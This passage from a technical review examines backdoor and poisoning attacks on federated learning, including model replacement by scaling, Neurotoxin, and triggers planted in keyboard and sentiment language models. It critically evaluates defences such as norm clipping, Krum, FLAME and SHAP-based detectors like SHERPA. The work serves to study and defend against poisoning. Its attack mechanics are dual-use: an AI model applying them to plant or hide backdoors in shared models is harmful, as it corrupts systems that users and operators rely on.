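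Neurotoxin weakened the link between how rare a trigger is and how long its backdoor survives, since its one-word triggers were common words for skin colours. After a user typed one of these words, the keyboard suggested the rest of an insulting sentence one word at a time. Zhang and colleagues also planted backdoors in models that classify tweets or film reviews as positive or negative, using ordinary trigger sentences such as "I have seen many films by this director".

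Most of these networks were small recurrent ones, a design no longer used in modern language models. The largest in Zhang and colleagues' list of tasks was GPT-2, with 120 million weights. Organisations that fine-tune a current language model together start from a far larger network that has already finished its main training. Backdoors in the older experiments lasted longest when the attacker planted them late in training, which suggests that fine-tuning could favour the attacker. But fine-tuning often adjusts only a small set of added weights, which might leave fewer idle ones in which to hide a backdoor. Lian and colleagues list as an open question whether attackers gain anything by dividing a text trigger among themselves in federated instruction tuning, where participants jointly train a model on examples of requests and good answers.

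## The case that ordinary safeguards contain the threat

Some researchers consider the danger manageable because model replacement requires a very large update, and a lasting backdoor usually requires an attacker who can participate repeatedly. A server can cap the length of every update with almost no extra computation, and it will rarely select a malicious participant from among millions. Several of these researchers worked at Google, which uses federated learning for word suggestions in its Gboard keyboard.

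### Norm clipping

The length of an update, also called its norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A server that uses norm clipping sets a bound $C$ and replaces each update $u$ with

$$\tilde{u} = u \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert u \rVert}\right)$$

An update shorter than $C$ stays as it is. A longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length $C$.

Suppose ten participants have equal weight in a round. Nine are honest and send updates of length 1, while the malicious one sends an update of length 10. Averaging divides each update by ten, so the malicious update moves the shared model by 1.0 and each honest update moves it by 0.1. Together, the nine honest updates would move the model by at most 0.9, if they all pointed in the same direction, and by 0.3 if they were perpendicular to one another.

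Now the server clips each update to a maximum length of $C = 1$. The honest updates do not change, but the malicious one shrinks to length 1, which undoes the tenfold scaling the attacker used to cancel the averaging. The malicious update then moves the model by 0.1.

A clipped malicious update still changes the model. If the attacker can push the model by 0.1 in its chosen direction each time it takes part, ten pushes add up to 1.0, provided honest training doesn't reverse them. Clipping therefore slows the attack, and its success then depends on how often the attacker takes part and how quickly honest participants undo the damage. Clipping may have no effect on an attacker that trains on poisoned data without scaling up its update.

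The choice of bound also matters. With $C = 3$, the malicious participant in the example could still move the model by 0.3. With $C = 0.5$, the server would also halve every honest update, so the model would learn more slowly.

### Clipping and noise in practice

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested clipping on digits handwritten by 3,383 people. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s written by 30 particular people as 1s. The attacker added no mark to the digits, so the closest thing to a trigger was those people's handwriting. Unlike in earlier experiments, honest participants could hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits.

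The server picked 30 participants per round. The researchers compared attacks with one malicious participant in every round, equivalent to 3.3% of all participants (about 112 people), and attacks with one in every tenth round, equivalent to 0.33% (about 11 people). They concluded that the attack weakens once the malicious share falls below 1%.

The attacker was assumed to know the bound on update length and to train its update to fit within it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on the main task, even with a malicious participant in every round. With 30 participants sharing a round, an update of length 3 can move the model by only 0.1. A bound of 5 was too loose to work on its own.

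It worked better when the server also added noise, an independent random number for each weight:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \tilde{u}_i + z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $m$ is the number of participants in the round and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The noise is meant to mask the small changes that make up a backdoor, while the main task should survive because many participants reinforce it in every round. This assumes that the backdoor is more fragile than the main task.

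The technique comes from differential privacy, a guarantee that the result of a computation would be almost equally likely without any one person's data. If no participant's data can affect the model much, poisoned data cannot either. But a meaningful privacy guarantee needs a lot of noise, so Sun and colleagues used a smaller amount that happened to work. They offer no method for choosing the bound or the noise level.

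Later tests gave mixed results. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) repeated the handwriting experiment in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*. A bound of 5 with added noise cut the backdoor's success rate from about 88% to 16%. Text models were harder to protect. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still had success rates of 60% to 70% with a bound of 10. In a model that classifies the sentiment of tweets, the success rate was 43% with a bound of 15, and adding noise lowered it only to 35%.

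Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already tried clipping with noise. Their backdoor still worked if the attacker controlled 5% of the participants in a round (50 of 1,000). Settings strict enough to stop it also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

### Krum and the coordinate-wise median

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits how far outliers can shift the result. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that if a server uses any fixed weighted average, a single participant who can send arbitrary values can control the result. Such participants are usually called "Byzantine". The proof uses the same algebra as model replacement.

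Their alternative, Krum, looks for the update with the closest neighbours. If the server receives $m$ updates and expects at most $f$ malicious ones, it gives each update the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $m - f - 2$ updates nearest to $u_i$. The update with the lowest score becomes the whole change for that round.

Suppose a model has one weight and five participants send updates of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and 10, with $f = 1$, so each score uses the two nearest neighbours. The update 1.0 has the lowest score, 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and the update 10 scores about 153. Krum picks 1.0, whereas the average is 2.86. Using only near neighbours matters because several attackers could otherwise shift the centre of all updates by sending extreme values, and another could then place its update there.

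Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee requires $2f + 2 < m$, where $f$ of the $m$ participants are malicious. It also assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution and that they vary little compared with the length of the true gradient. With ten participants, one of them malicious, the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient must be less than about a fifth of the gradient's length. This condition is hardest to satisfy near the end of training, when many attackers prefer to strike, because the gradient has become small but participants' data still differ.

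Krum also discards every participant's update but one. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 participants and uneven data. Accuracy was 86.6% with plain averaging, 46.9% with Krum, and 86.2% with Multi-Krum, which selects several updates and averages them. Multi-Krum had no theoretical guarantee until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, proved that it is robust, with bounds never worse than those for Krum.

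The coordinate-wise median treats every weight separately and takes the middle of the values that participants send. In the example above it gives 1.1. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed this rule for $m$ participants with $n$ examples each, of whom a share $\alpha$ is malicious. For certain well-behaved learning problems, the error in the learned weights is of the order of

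$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}} + \frac{1}{n}$$

The first term is the damage from malicious participants. It shrinks if each participant has more data, but recruiting more participants does not reduce it if the malicious share stays the same.

Yin and colleagues assume that every participant's data come from the same distribution and that the gradients have limited variance and skewness. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that without the limit on skewness, the median's worst-case error is larger than the best achievable error by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of weights. For a network with ten million weights, this factor is about 3,000.

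Even under favourable assumptions, these theorems limit only the model's overall error. A model with a backdoor is accurate on almost all inputs, so its overall error may be well within that limit.

### FLTrust and FLAME

A server with some clean data of its own does not have to rely on the majority. In Cao, Fang and colleagues' *FLTrust* (2020), the server trains on about 100 clean examples in each round to produce its own update, $u_0$. It then gives every participant a trust score based on the angle between the two updates:

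$$T_i = \max\bigl(0, \cos(u_i, u_0)\bigr)$$

The server rescales all updates to the length of $u_0$ and averages them, weighted by their trust scores. Suppose nine honest updates each have a score of 0.8 and a malicious one has a score of 0.1. The malicious update then gets 0.1 / 7.3, or 1.4%, of the total weight, however long it was originally.

FLTrust needs clean data that resemble the participants' data as a whole. Cao and colleagues consider such data affordable to collect and note that Google had employees type on Gboard to create such a data set. In their tests, the method withstood attacks by up to 60% of participants. Even at 60%, the error rate on handwritten digits was 4%, the same as with plain averaging and no attack.

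Most of this evidence concerns sabotage, however. The attack Cao and colleagues designed specifically against FLTrust was untargeted. Of the existing attacks they list in their tests, the only backdoor attack relies on scaling, which FLTrust's design cancels. A score for the direction of a whole update may also reveal little about a backdoor that makes up only a small part of the update.

FLAME combines three safeguards and needs no clean data. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, first group the updated models by the angles between them. They require the group to contain more than half of the participants and discard everything outside it. They then clip the remaining updates to the median length of all updates in that round, so the bound tightens automatically as updates become shorter during training. Finally, they add noise in proportion to this length. If $C_t$ is the median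 length in round $t$, the noise has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \lambda C_t, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2 \ln \frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ express the strength of the differential privacy guarantee, and smaller values mean a stronger one.

FLAME assumes that more than half of the participants are honest. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that a model with enough differential privacy is free of backdoors, but they prove the relevant results only for linear models and rely on experiments for neural networks. Their formula suggests that the guarantee is weak in practice. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, $\lambda$ is about 4.8, so the noise on each weight would be almost five times the length of an entire typical update, which would make the model useless. A working system needs a much smaller $\lambda$ and therefore a much larger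 $\varepsilon$.

### The argument from scale

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most research assumes attackers control far too many participants. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the participants, a common assumption in research on untargeted attacks, would control 250 million phones. They consider up to 0.1% realistic for an attacker that only poisons data and up to 0.01% for one that takes over the learning software. For Gboard, 0.01% would still be 100,000 phones. Buying that many would cost $2.5 million at the $25 per device they suggest, and the attacker would also have to break into each phone's software and keep its malicious code up to date. They add that anyone capable of this could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware.

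Selecting participants at random reduces the attacker's influence further. In their largest experiment, the server picked 50 of 34,000 participants in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% of participants were malicious, one would expect the server to pick a malicious one in only two or three rounds.

Plain averaging held up fairly well in these tests, although the published figures for handwritten characters conflict. The paper's introduction gives a loss of 2 percentage points for data poisoning at 0.1% and 10 points for model poisoning at 0.01%, while the results section gives about 5 and 2 points, respectively. The loss was at most 1 point at realistic shares with norm clipping, Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each weight before averaging. Clipping protected the model about as well as the more elaborate rules and takes far less computation. With 5,000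 participants in a round, Krum would have to compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates.

All these experiments measured untargeted poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues chose it because it affects every user and a small loss of accuracy can go unnoticed for a long time. In their appendix, they accept that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, even though it has no effect as untargeted poisoning. Their estimate of how many phones an attacker could control applies to backdoors too, but their finding that so few compromised phones do little harm does not necessarily apply. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' Reddit experiment, 0.01% of the participants were enough to plant a backdoor when the server used plain averaging.

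### What a certified guarantee promises

The rules above come with test results or limits on overall error. A certified defence instead guarantees that the model's answer to a particular input would stay the same under any attack below a certain size, whatever method the attacker used.

A simple voting scheme can provide such a guarantee. Suppose an operator splits 100 participants into 20 separate groups, trains one model per group and lets the models vote. For one picture, 15 models vote "car" and five vote "bird". Four malicious participants can corrupt at most four models, so the worst possible result is 11 votes to nine and "car" still wins. A fifth could tie the vote, so the certificate for this picture covers up to four malicious participants. If the original vote were 11 to nine, the picture would have no protection against even one.

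CRFL (certifiably robust federated learning), a defence from 2021, produces certificates against backdoors by clipping the shared model's weights and adding noise to them. The noise makes two slightly different models likely to give the same answer. If an attack has changed the weights only slightly, the model will therefore give the same answers as a clean model on many inputs.

This guarantee is valuable because the defender does not need to know the trigger, but it applies only while the attack stays below the threshold, and only to inputs that receive a certificate. Certified defences were also less accurate in Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, where CRFL reached 64.1% and a certified defence that combines several models reached 74.2%, against 86.6% for plain averaging.

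### Results under common settings

Researchers usually test their own defence under conditions they have chosen. In *BackFed*, Dao and colleagues compared defences under the same settings, with 10% of participants malicious. The attacks were multi-shot and did not use scaling. The table shows their percentage success rates on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last 30 rounds of a 300-round attack. IBA, like A3FL, optimises its trigger.

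| Defence | Fixed pattern | Divided pattern | Edge cases | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2 | 37.8 | 46.6 | 96.9 | 100.0 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 9.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Median | 59.5 | 16.2 | 50.7 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 1.8 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 100.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2 | 3.4 | 35.4 | 60.5 | 100.0 |
| FLAME | 84.2 | 49.6 | 58.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 |

Norm clipping did little against most of these repeated attacks, but it cut the success rate of a scaled single-round attack from 99.4% to 0.0%. This is expected, because a scaled attack relies on a large update and clipping limits update size.

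Krum, by contrast, did well against most repeated attacks, but the scaled attack succeeded 75.8% of the time. Dao and colleagues explain that the scaled malicious updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, which gave them good scores. Krum's results also depended on the data. On handwritten characters, it reduced the fixed pattern's success rate to 0.2%, but edge-case backdoors succeeded 96.5% of the time.

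FLAME did worse than no defence in every column except the last, where both failed completely. In the fixed-pattern attack, it caught 11.5% of the malicious updates, and only 4.1% of the updates it flagged were malicious. Dao and colleagues measured this in rounds with at least one attacker among ten participants, so random flagging would have been right at least 10% of the time. The malicious updates evidently looked more typical than many honest ones, a known risk when participants' data are uneven.

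Some of the differences may come from the server's step size. Dao and colleagues found that a larger step plants a backdoor faster and makes it fade faster. They standardised the step only for defences that use one. This could help explain why the fixed pattern peaked at 90.9% under the median and 70.5% under plain averaging, but stayed above 50% after the attack for only six rounds under the median, compared with 263 under plain averaging.

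The comparison also favours Multi-Krum because the researchers gave the server the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real operator would have to guess. Multi-Krum still could not stop IBA. No update filter can fully stop an attack whose optimised trigger already fools a clean model much of the time.

These results show that a defence's success against general sabotage or a single scaled update does not reliably predict how well it will handle a patient attacker. They do not refute the argument from scale, because a malicious share of 10% is a hundred times Shejwalkar and colleagues' upper limit for data poisoning.

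### Why a single defence leaves a gap

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, offer a theory that explains much of this pattern. They classify attacks by their deviation $\delta$, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest update that one would expect in a round:

$$\delta = \bigl\lVert\, \mathbb{E}[\bar{u}_{\text{honest}}] - \mathbb{E}[\bar{u}_{\text{malicious}}] \,\bigr\rVert$$

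Outlier detection and robust aggregation work well when $\delta$ is large. Fenaux and colleagues call these defences the anvil. The hammer is a defence that removes a backdoor after aggregation, for instance by training the shared model further on clean data. It works well when $\delta$ is small, because a weakly planted backdoor disappears before the extra training damages the rest of the model.

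Suppose the anvil stops every attack with a deviation above $\delta_1$ and the hammer removes every backdoor with a deviation below $\delta_2$. An attacker facing both can succeed only if

$$\delta_2 \le \delta \le \delta_1$$

If $\delta_2$ is larger than $\delta_1$, no such value exists. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences meets this condition. The theory also explains why adding safeguards does not always help. FLAME has three, but in their analysis all three allow small deviations by several attackers at once.

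Fenaux and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with 20 participants and an unusually strong attacker that knows the server's rule and sees every honest update before sending its own. They justify this choice by analogy with cryptography, where a system that withstands the strongest attacker will also withstand weaker ones. With this knowledge, the attacker could shape its updates to get past each defence when the defences were tested individually.

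The hammer was a form of fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images, slightly fewer than an average participant holds. The first two columns of figures in the table give the number of malicious participants needed to push the attack success rate above 50%. The last two describe the combined defence with just enough attackers to break it, or with eight if it did not break.

| Defence | Attackers needed, alone | Attackers needed, with fine-tuning | Attack success rate, combined | Clean accuracy, combined |
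|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |

The median of means splits updates into random groups, averages each group, and takes the median of those averages. Multi-Metrics compares updates using three distance measures and keeps the 30% with the best scores. Fine-tuning alone failed against a single attacker.

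Three combinations withstood eight attackers out of 20, also on uneven data and on handwritten digits. Fenaux and colleagues describe them as undefeated, but with Multi-Metrics the trigger still worked on more than a third of inputs. With eight attackers, the three combinations also had a clean accuracy 5 to 10 percentage points below the undefended model's 84.6%.

The evidence for the conjecture is encouraging but limited. The tests used small image models and attacks designed by Fenaux and colleagues, and a better attack might still evade the defence. The defence also reintroduces the need for clean data on the server, which Dao and colleagues rule out for privacy reasons.

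### When the reassuring view holds

The number of participants matters most. If a keyboard app has ten million users, 1,000 of whom take part in each round, and 0.01% of all users are malicious, the server selects a malicious user about once every ten rounds. After clipping, that user has a thousandth of the influence in that round. In a consortium of ten hospitals, one dishonest member takes part in every round with a tenth of the influence, so over ten rounds it has a thousand times as much influence as the keyboard's malicious users combined. The smallest attack that Fenaux and colleagues tested, one participant out of 20, is much closer to the hospital case than to the keyboard case.

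The share of malicious participants also stays small only if the operator can keep out fake ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already do this, and argue that an operator who cannot should fix that problem before using federated learning. They consider model poisoning unlikely in consortia because of contracts and professional IT departments. A member's own customers or patients could still supply poisoned data. Such data had no effect in their tests with 50 organisations, but those tests again measured only overall accuracy.

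Ordinary safeguards also depend on honest participants having examples that correct the backdoor. Participants in Sun and colleagues' experiments could have such examples, which helps explain the favourable results. An attacker who chooses rare inputs removes this protection. The Neurotoxin attack also weakens it, and its backdoors lasted longer than ordinary ones even though the server clipped every update.

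## The case for comparing which input features each update relies on

Krum, FLAME and norm clipping all judge an update by its parameter values. An attacker cares about those values only because of how they make the model behave, so some researchers want the server to examine that behaviour directly by comparing the feature attributions of clients' models on a few probe inputs. An attacker may be able to make its weights look ordinary, but a model trained to read 1s as 7s or to react to a sticker has to treat at least some inputs differently from an honest client's model.

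The fullest version of this argument comes from Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues, in *SHERPA*, a defence that compares participants' SHAP scores.

### Why weights can mislead

Two models can have different weights and still behave identically. Take a network with one positive input $x$ and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies $x$ by an incoming weight, then the network multiplies each result by an outgoing weight and adds them up. With incoming weights of 1 and 2 and outgoing weights of 3 and 1, the output is $3x + 2x = 5x$. Swapping the two units gives incoming weights of 2 and 1 and outgoing weights of 1 and 3, and the output is still $5x$. Yet the cosine similarity between the two lists of weights, (1, 2, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 1, 3), is only 0.67, so a filter that compares angles would treat the models as quite different.

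Nearly identical weights can also produce very different behaviour. Suppose a digit classifier has a million weights, and its last layer uses about 130 of them to compute the score for each digit. Exchanging the weights for "1" with those for "7" makes the model swap the two digits, although more than 99.9% of its weights have not changed.

Sandeepa and colleagues derive both points in an appendix, but their first derivation has a gap. They alter one layer, compensate by multiplying the next layer's weights by a factor $\alpha$, and conclude that a suitable $\alpha$ can make the cosine similarity very low. But multiplying a whole layer by one positive number does not change its direction, so the similarity stays at 1. The conclusion is correct, but the argument needs a different factor for each weight, or a reordering of units like the one above.

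Differences in the order of hidden units are less of a problem in federated learning than for models trained separately. Honest participants begin each round from the same shared weights, so one round of training is unlikely to reorder their hidden units. A server can also compare updates instead of whole models, which removes the shared weights and makes a change to the last layer more visible. The concern that comparing weights can miss malicious updates has better support from experiments, since FLAME missed most of them in Dao and colleagues' fixed-pattern attack.

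### What attributions add to predictions

Sandeepa and colleagues object to comparing models' behaviour by their predictions alone, because each prediction contains little information and the server has few inputs to test. A digit classifier gives ten probabilities for a picture, while SHAP gives each of the picture's 784 pixels a score for each of the ten classes, or 7,840 numbers in total.

In one example, the strokes of a handwritten 3 have high positive scores for class 3 and little importance for the other classes in an honest participant's model. When a participant has trained on random labels, its model's scores are scattered over several classes.

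In a second demonstration, the attacker labelled all its training pictures as 3. When the server tests the resulting model on a 3, both the prediction and the attributions look much like those of an honest participant's model. The poisoning becomes visible only when the server tests another digit, such as a 6, which the model also classifies as a 3. A server can therefore miss poisoned behaviour by choosing the wrong test input even when the attack has no trigger, and if there is one, the server may not have the input needed to reveal the poisoning.

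### MOAT and its threshold

Manna, Kasyap and Tripathy had already used SHAP to look for malicious participants in MOAT, a 2021 defence against targeted poisoning. MOAT converts participants' SHAP scores into z-scores, which express how many standard deviations a value lies from the average:

$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $s_i$ is participant $i$'s score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all participants' scores. MOAT treats a participant as an anomaly if its z-score passes a threshold $\varepsilon$. Sandeepa and colleagues criticise this because a good threshold is hard to estimate in advance and can vary greatly between data sets.

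Z-scores also have a problem when there are several attackers, because attackers influence the average and the standard deviation. Suppose all honest participants have one SHAP score and all attackers have another. If attackers make up a share $p$ of the participants, their z-scores have the size

$$|z| = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

The distance between the two scores cancels out, so it makes no difference how unusual the attackers' models are. A single attacker among ten participants has a z-score of 3. With three attackers this falls to 1.5, and with eight it falls to 0.5, while the two honest participants have z-scores of 2. A threshold of 2.5 would catch the single attacker but miss all three attackers in a group of three. Real scores vary more than this, but the effect remains.

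### How SHERPA works

SHERPA replaces the threshold on z-scores with clustering. It uses HDBSCAN, the same algorithm that FLAME applies to weights.

The server first needs probe inputs. Sandeepa and colleagues suggest taking them from the data the service provider used to train the first version of the model. Generated data, random values or an all-zero input would also work. The probes do not need labels, because SHERPA never checks whether a prediction is correct.

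For each probe, the server computes one list of SHAP scores for each participant and class, so 20 participants and ten classes produce 200 lists. The list for class 7 records which pixels raised or lowered a model's score for 7, even if the probe shows another digit.

HDBSCAN then groups similar lists, without needing to know how many groups there should be. It measures how far apart two lists $a$ and $b$ are by their mutual reachability distance,

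$$d_{\text{mreach}}(a,b) = \max\{\,d_{\text{core}}(a),\; d_{\text{core}}(b),\; d(a,b)\,\}$$

where $d(a,b)$ is the ordinary distance between them and $d_{\text{core}}(a)$ is the distance from $a$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. Suppose a poisoned list is 2 units from an honest one, but its fifth-nearest neighbour is 4 units away. With $k = 5$, the distance becomes 4. This pushes isolated lists further from dense groups, so an attacker gains less by coming close to one honest participant.

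If all participants are honest, their lists for class 7 should form one cluster, their lists for class 3 another, and so on. A cluster that contains lists for several classes is therefore suspect, and each list in such a cluster adds one point to its participant's suspicion score. HDBSCAN labels lists that fit no cluster as outliers, and SHERPA treats the outliers as one more cluster.

Finally, the server excludes participants whose suspicion score is above the average. It reduces the influence of the others by the factor

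$$1 - \frac{S_i}{|C|\,r}$$

where $S_i$ is the suspicion score, $|C|$ the number of classes and $r$ the number of probes. With ten classes and two probes, a participant with three points keeps 85% of its usual weight, provided that three points is below the average.

This procedure can work even when most participants are malicious. Suppose 16 of 20 participants train on random labels, and all their lists are grouped into one mixed cluster. Each attacker then has ten points, the four honest participants have none, and the average is eight, so the server excludes all 16 attackers. Krum and FLAME cannot do this because they assume an honest majority.

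However, the average is a risky threshold when nobody is attacking. If two of an honest participant's lists, for different classes, are outliers and everyone else has no points, that participant is above the average and the server excludes it. Sandeepa and colleagues report no detection results for rounds without attackers.

### Three participants who swap 1 and 7

Sandeepa and colleagues illustrate the clustering with ten participants, three of whom swap the labels on their 1s and 7s. In a two-dimensional map of the SHAP lists, the other eight digits form clean clusters because the attackers did not tamper with those digits. The remaining two clusters are mixed, and one of them contains the honest participants' lists for class 1 together with the attackers' lists for class 7.

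The attackers' models have learned to label the shape of a 1 as "7", so the input features they rely on for "7" look like the features other participants' models rely on for "1". The map therefore identifies the unusual participants and, unlike a distance between weights, also shows which labels they swapped.

Even in this clear case, the published pseudocode fails to single out the attackers, because it adds a point for every list in a mixed cluster, including the honest ones. With one probe, each of the ten participants has one list in each of the two mixed clusters, so everyone has two points and the average is two. The server then removes everyone if it excludes participants at the average, or no one if it excludes only those above it. In their prose, Sandeepa and colleagues describe the suspect as the participant whose class label conflicts with the rest of its cluster, so a working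 version presumably compares each list's label with the most common label in its cluster. That would catch the three attackers here because the other seven participants are honest, but it would fail if seven of the ten swapped the labels.

SHERPA's resistance to a malicious majority therefore depends on the attackers forming their own clusters. They do so when they use random labels, but when they swap labels consistently, their lists fall among the honest ones.

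### Results with random labels

In the main experiments, ten of the 20 participants trained on random labels for 20 rounds. Sandeepa and colleagues chose random labels because they damage the model more than targeted ones. The experiments used two image data sets, MNIST (digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and two network traffic data sets, NSL-KDD and 5G-NIDD. The model had to distinguish ordinary traffic from denial-of-service attacks in NSL-KDD and from UDP floods in 5G-NIDD. All figures in the table are percentages.

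| Data set | Accuracy, no attackers | Accuracy, attacked, no defence | Accuracy, attacked, SHERPA | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87.5 | 76.9 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 71.4 | 66.6 | 70.8 | 92.0 | 6.0 |
| NSL-KDD | 95.7 | 93.8 | 95.3 | 98.0 | 24.4 |
| 5G-NIDD | 99.4 | 92.6 | 98.9 | 86.0 | 16.4 |

SHERPA restored almost all of the lost accuracy on every data set, but it excluded many honest participants on network traffic data. On NSL-KDD, it removed about a quarter of them to regain 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, which is not worthwhile if the excluded participants have unusual data.

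Sandeepa and colleagues attribute weak results in such tasks to the small number of classes. With two classes, each probe provides only two lists per participant, so there is little to cluster. More probes can help. On CelebA, where the model had to classify photographs of faces as male or female, going from one probe to five raised the true positive rate from 60% to 100% and cut the false positive rate from 45.7% to 8.6%. On MNIST, a second probe cut the false positive rate from 15.4% to 1.4%.

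A shortage of probes cannot fully explain the traffic results, because the server already used ten. Increasing the number of participants in the NSL-KDD experiment from 20 to 100 did not help either, as the true positive rate fell from 98% to 88% and the false positive rate stayed at 24.4%.

The comparison with other defences used MNIST and 20 participants. FoolsGold, one of the three, weights participants by the cosine similarity of their past updates. Each cell shows the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate, in per cent.

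| Malicious share | SHERPA | Multi-Krum | FoolsGold | MOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 / 0 | 80 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 40 / 30 |
| 30% | 100 / 0 | 53.3 / 20 | 20 / 3 | 26.7 / 22.9 |
| 50% | 100 / 0 | 55 / 45 | 30 / 6 | 44 / 58 |
| 80% | 100 / 10 | 75 / 100 | 76.3 / unclear | 70 / 50 |

The last FoolsGold figure is unclear because the published false positive and true negative rates do not add up to 100%. When 80% of participants were malicious, SHERPA caught every attacker and wrongly flagged 10% of the honest participants. It therefore classified 98% of all participants correctly, but Sandeepa and colleagues' headline claim gives the 98% as the share of attackers identified.

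SHERPA clearly did best, but the conditions suited it. Multi-Krum has no guarantee when half or more of the participants are malicious, so its failure in the last two rows is expected. MOAT did little better than guessing, and at 50% it flagged honest participants more often than attackers. However, it was a defence against targeted poisoning, and Sandeepa and colleagues do not say which kind they used here.

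The experiments also do not compare SHERPA with a simpler detector that uses the models' predictions. A participant that trains on random labels produces a model that cannot recognise digits, so a server with a few labelled pictures could probably detect that model by checking its accuracy. Unlabelled pictures might be enough, since the honest models would mostly agree with one another. Sandeepa and colleagues argue that predictions contain too little information, but without this comparison, the experiments show only that SHAP scores can expose badly damaged models, not that the server needs SHAP to do so.

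### The nearest thing to a trigger

One of Sandeepa and colleagues' experiments resembles a backdoor with a semantic trigger. Three of ten participants each chose 1,000 photographs of people with black hair, labelled them all as male, and left their other photographs unchanged. Black hair then works somewhat like the racing stripes in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment, because both are ordinary features that lead the model to the attacker's answer.

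The attackers in this case wanted to spy on the other participants. When an honest participant trains on photographs of people with black hair, its update corrects the error and changes the shared model in a recognisable way. An attacker who watches for this change can infer that somebody's private data include black-haired people. The attack was 85.2% accurate with the poisoned updates in the shared model and 31.6% accurate without them.

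This shows that removing the malicious participants would protect the others' privacy. It is little evidence of whether SHERPA can find them, because Sandeepa and colleagues report no true or false positive rates for this experiment. Black hair is also common, so a server's own photographs would probably include it. A pattern that only the attacker knows would be a much harder test.

### An independent test with swapped labels

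In *FedLAD*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested SHERPA against an attack in which malicious participants swapped two classes. Sandeepa and colleagues report no detection rates for this kind of attack. Of the ten participants, 20% to 80% were malicious, and the data were uneven, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which is similar but has 100 classes instead of ten), and classifying news articles by topic.

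SHERPA was the worst of the five established defences at resisting the attack, behind Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and CONTRA, which compares updates by their angles. Xiong and colleagues suggest that SHAP's reliance on samples may cause it to miss important features. On news articles, SHERPA's model was slightly more accurate than those of the other four, but its results varied a lot between runs.

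All five defences failed when more than half of the participants were malicious. This contradicts the impression that SHERPA can handle a malicious majority, but it fits the 1 and 7 example, where swapped labels put honest and malicious participants in the same clusters. Uneven data may also have contributed, because honest participants with different mixes of classes may have different SHAP lists. Sandeepa and colleagues do not describe dividing their data unevenly.

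Xiong and colleagues were promoting a competing defence, FedLAD, so their test is not neutral. FedLAD keeps only updates that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Ten updates with millions of entries each are almost always linearly independent, so this rule should exclude hardly any of them, and it is unclear why FedLAD performed so much better than the alternatives. Even so, the test suggests that SHERPA's near-perfect figures may not carry over to other attacks and less convenient data.

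### A SHAP defence that faced a backdoor

Most work that combines SHAP with federated learning does not test planted triggers. *Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a scoping review, describes a defence against poisoning with artificially generated images, in which participants' models mask the pixels with the highest SHAP scores. In *FedXChain* (2026), Atmoko uses SHAP to decide how much to trust each participant when data are uneven. Atmoko's measure of how far explanations diverge ranges from 0.19 to 0.58 across network designs, so a detector has to allow for considerable variation. *FedSV* (Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut, 2025) calculates Shapley values for whole participants instead of input features, to measure how much each contributes to the shared model's accuracy.

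The closest to a direct test is by Singh, Roy and So (2025), in *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems*. Their system, ZTA-FL, trains a model to detect attacks on industrial equipment. An intermediate server computes SHAP scores for each participant's model on a shared validation set and gives the participant a stability score:

$$s_i = 1 - \frac{\lVert \phi_i - \phi_{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\lVert \phi_{\text{ref}} \rVert + \epsilon}$$

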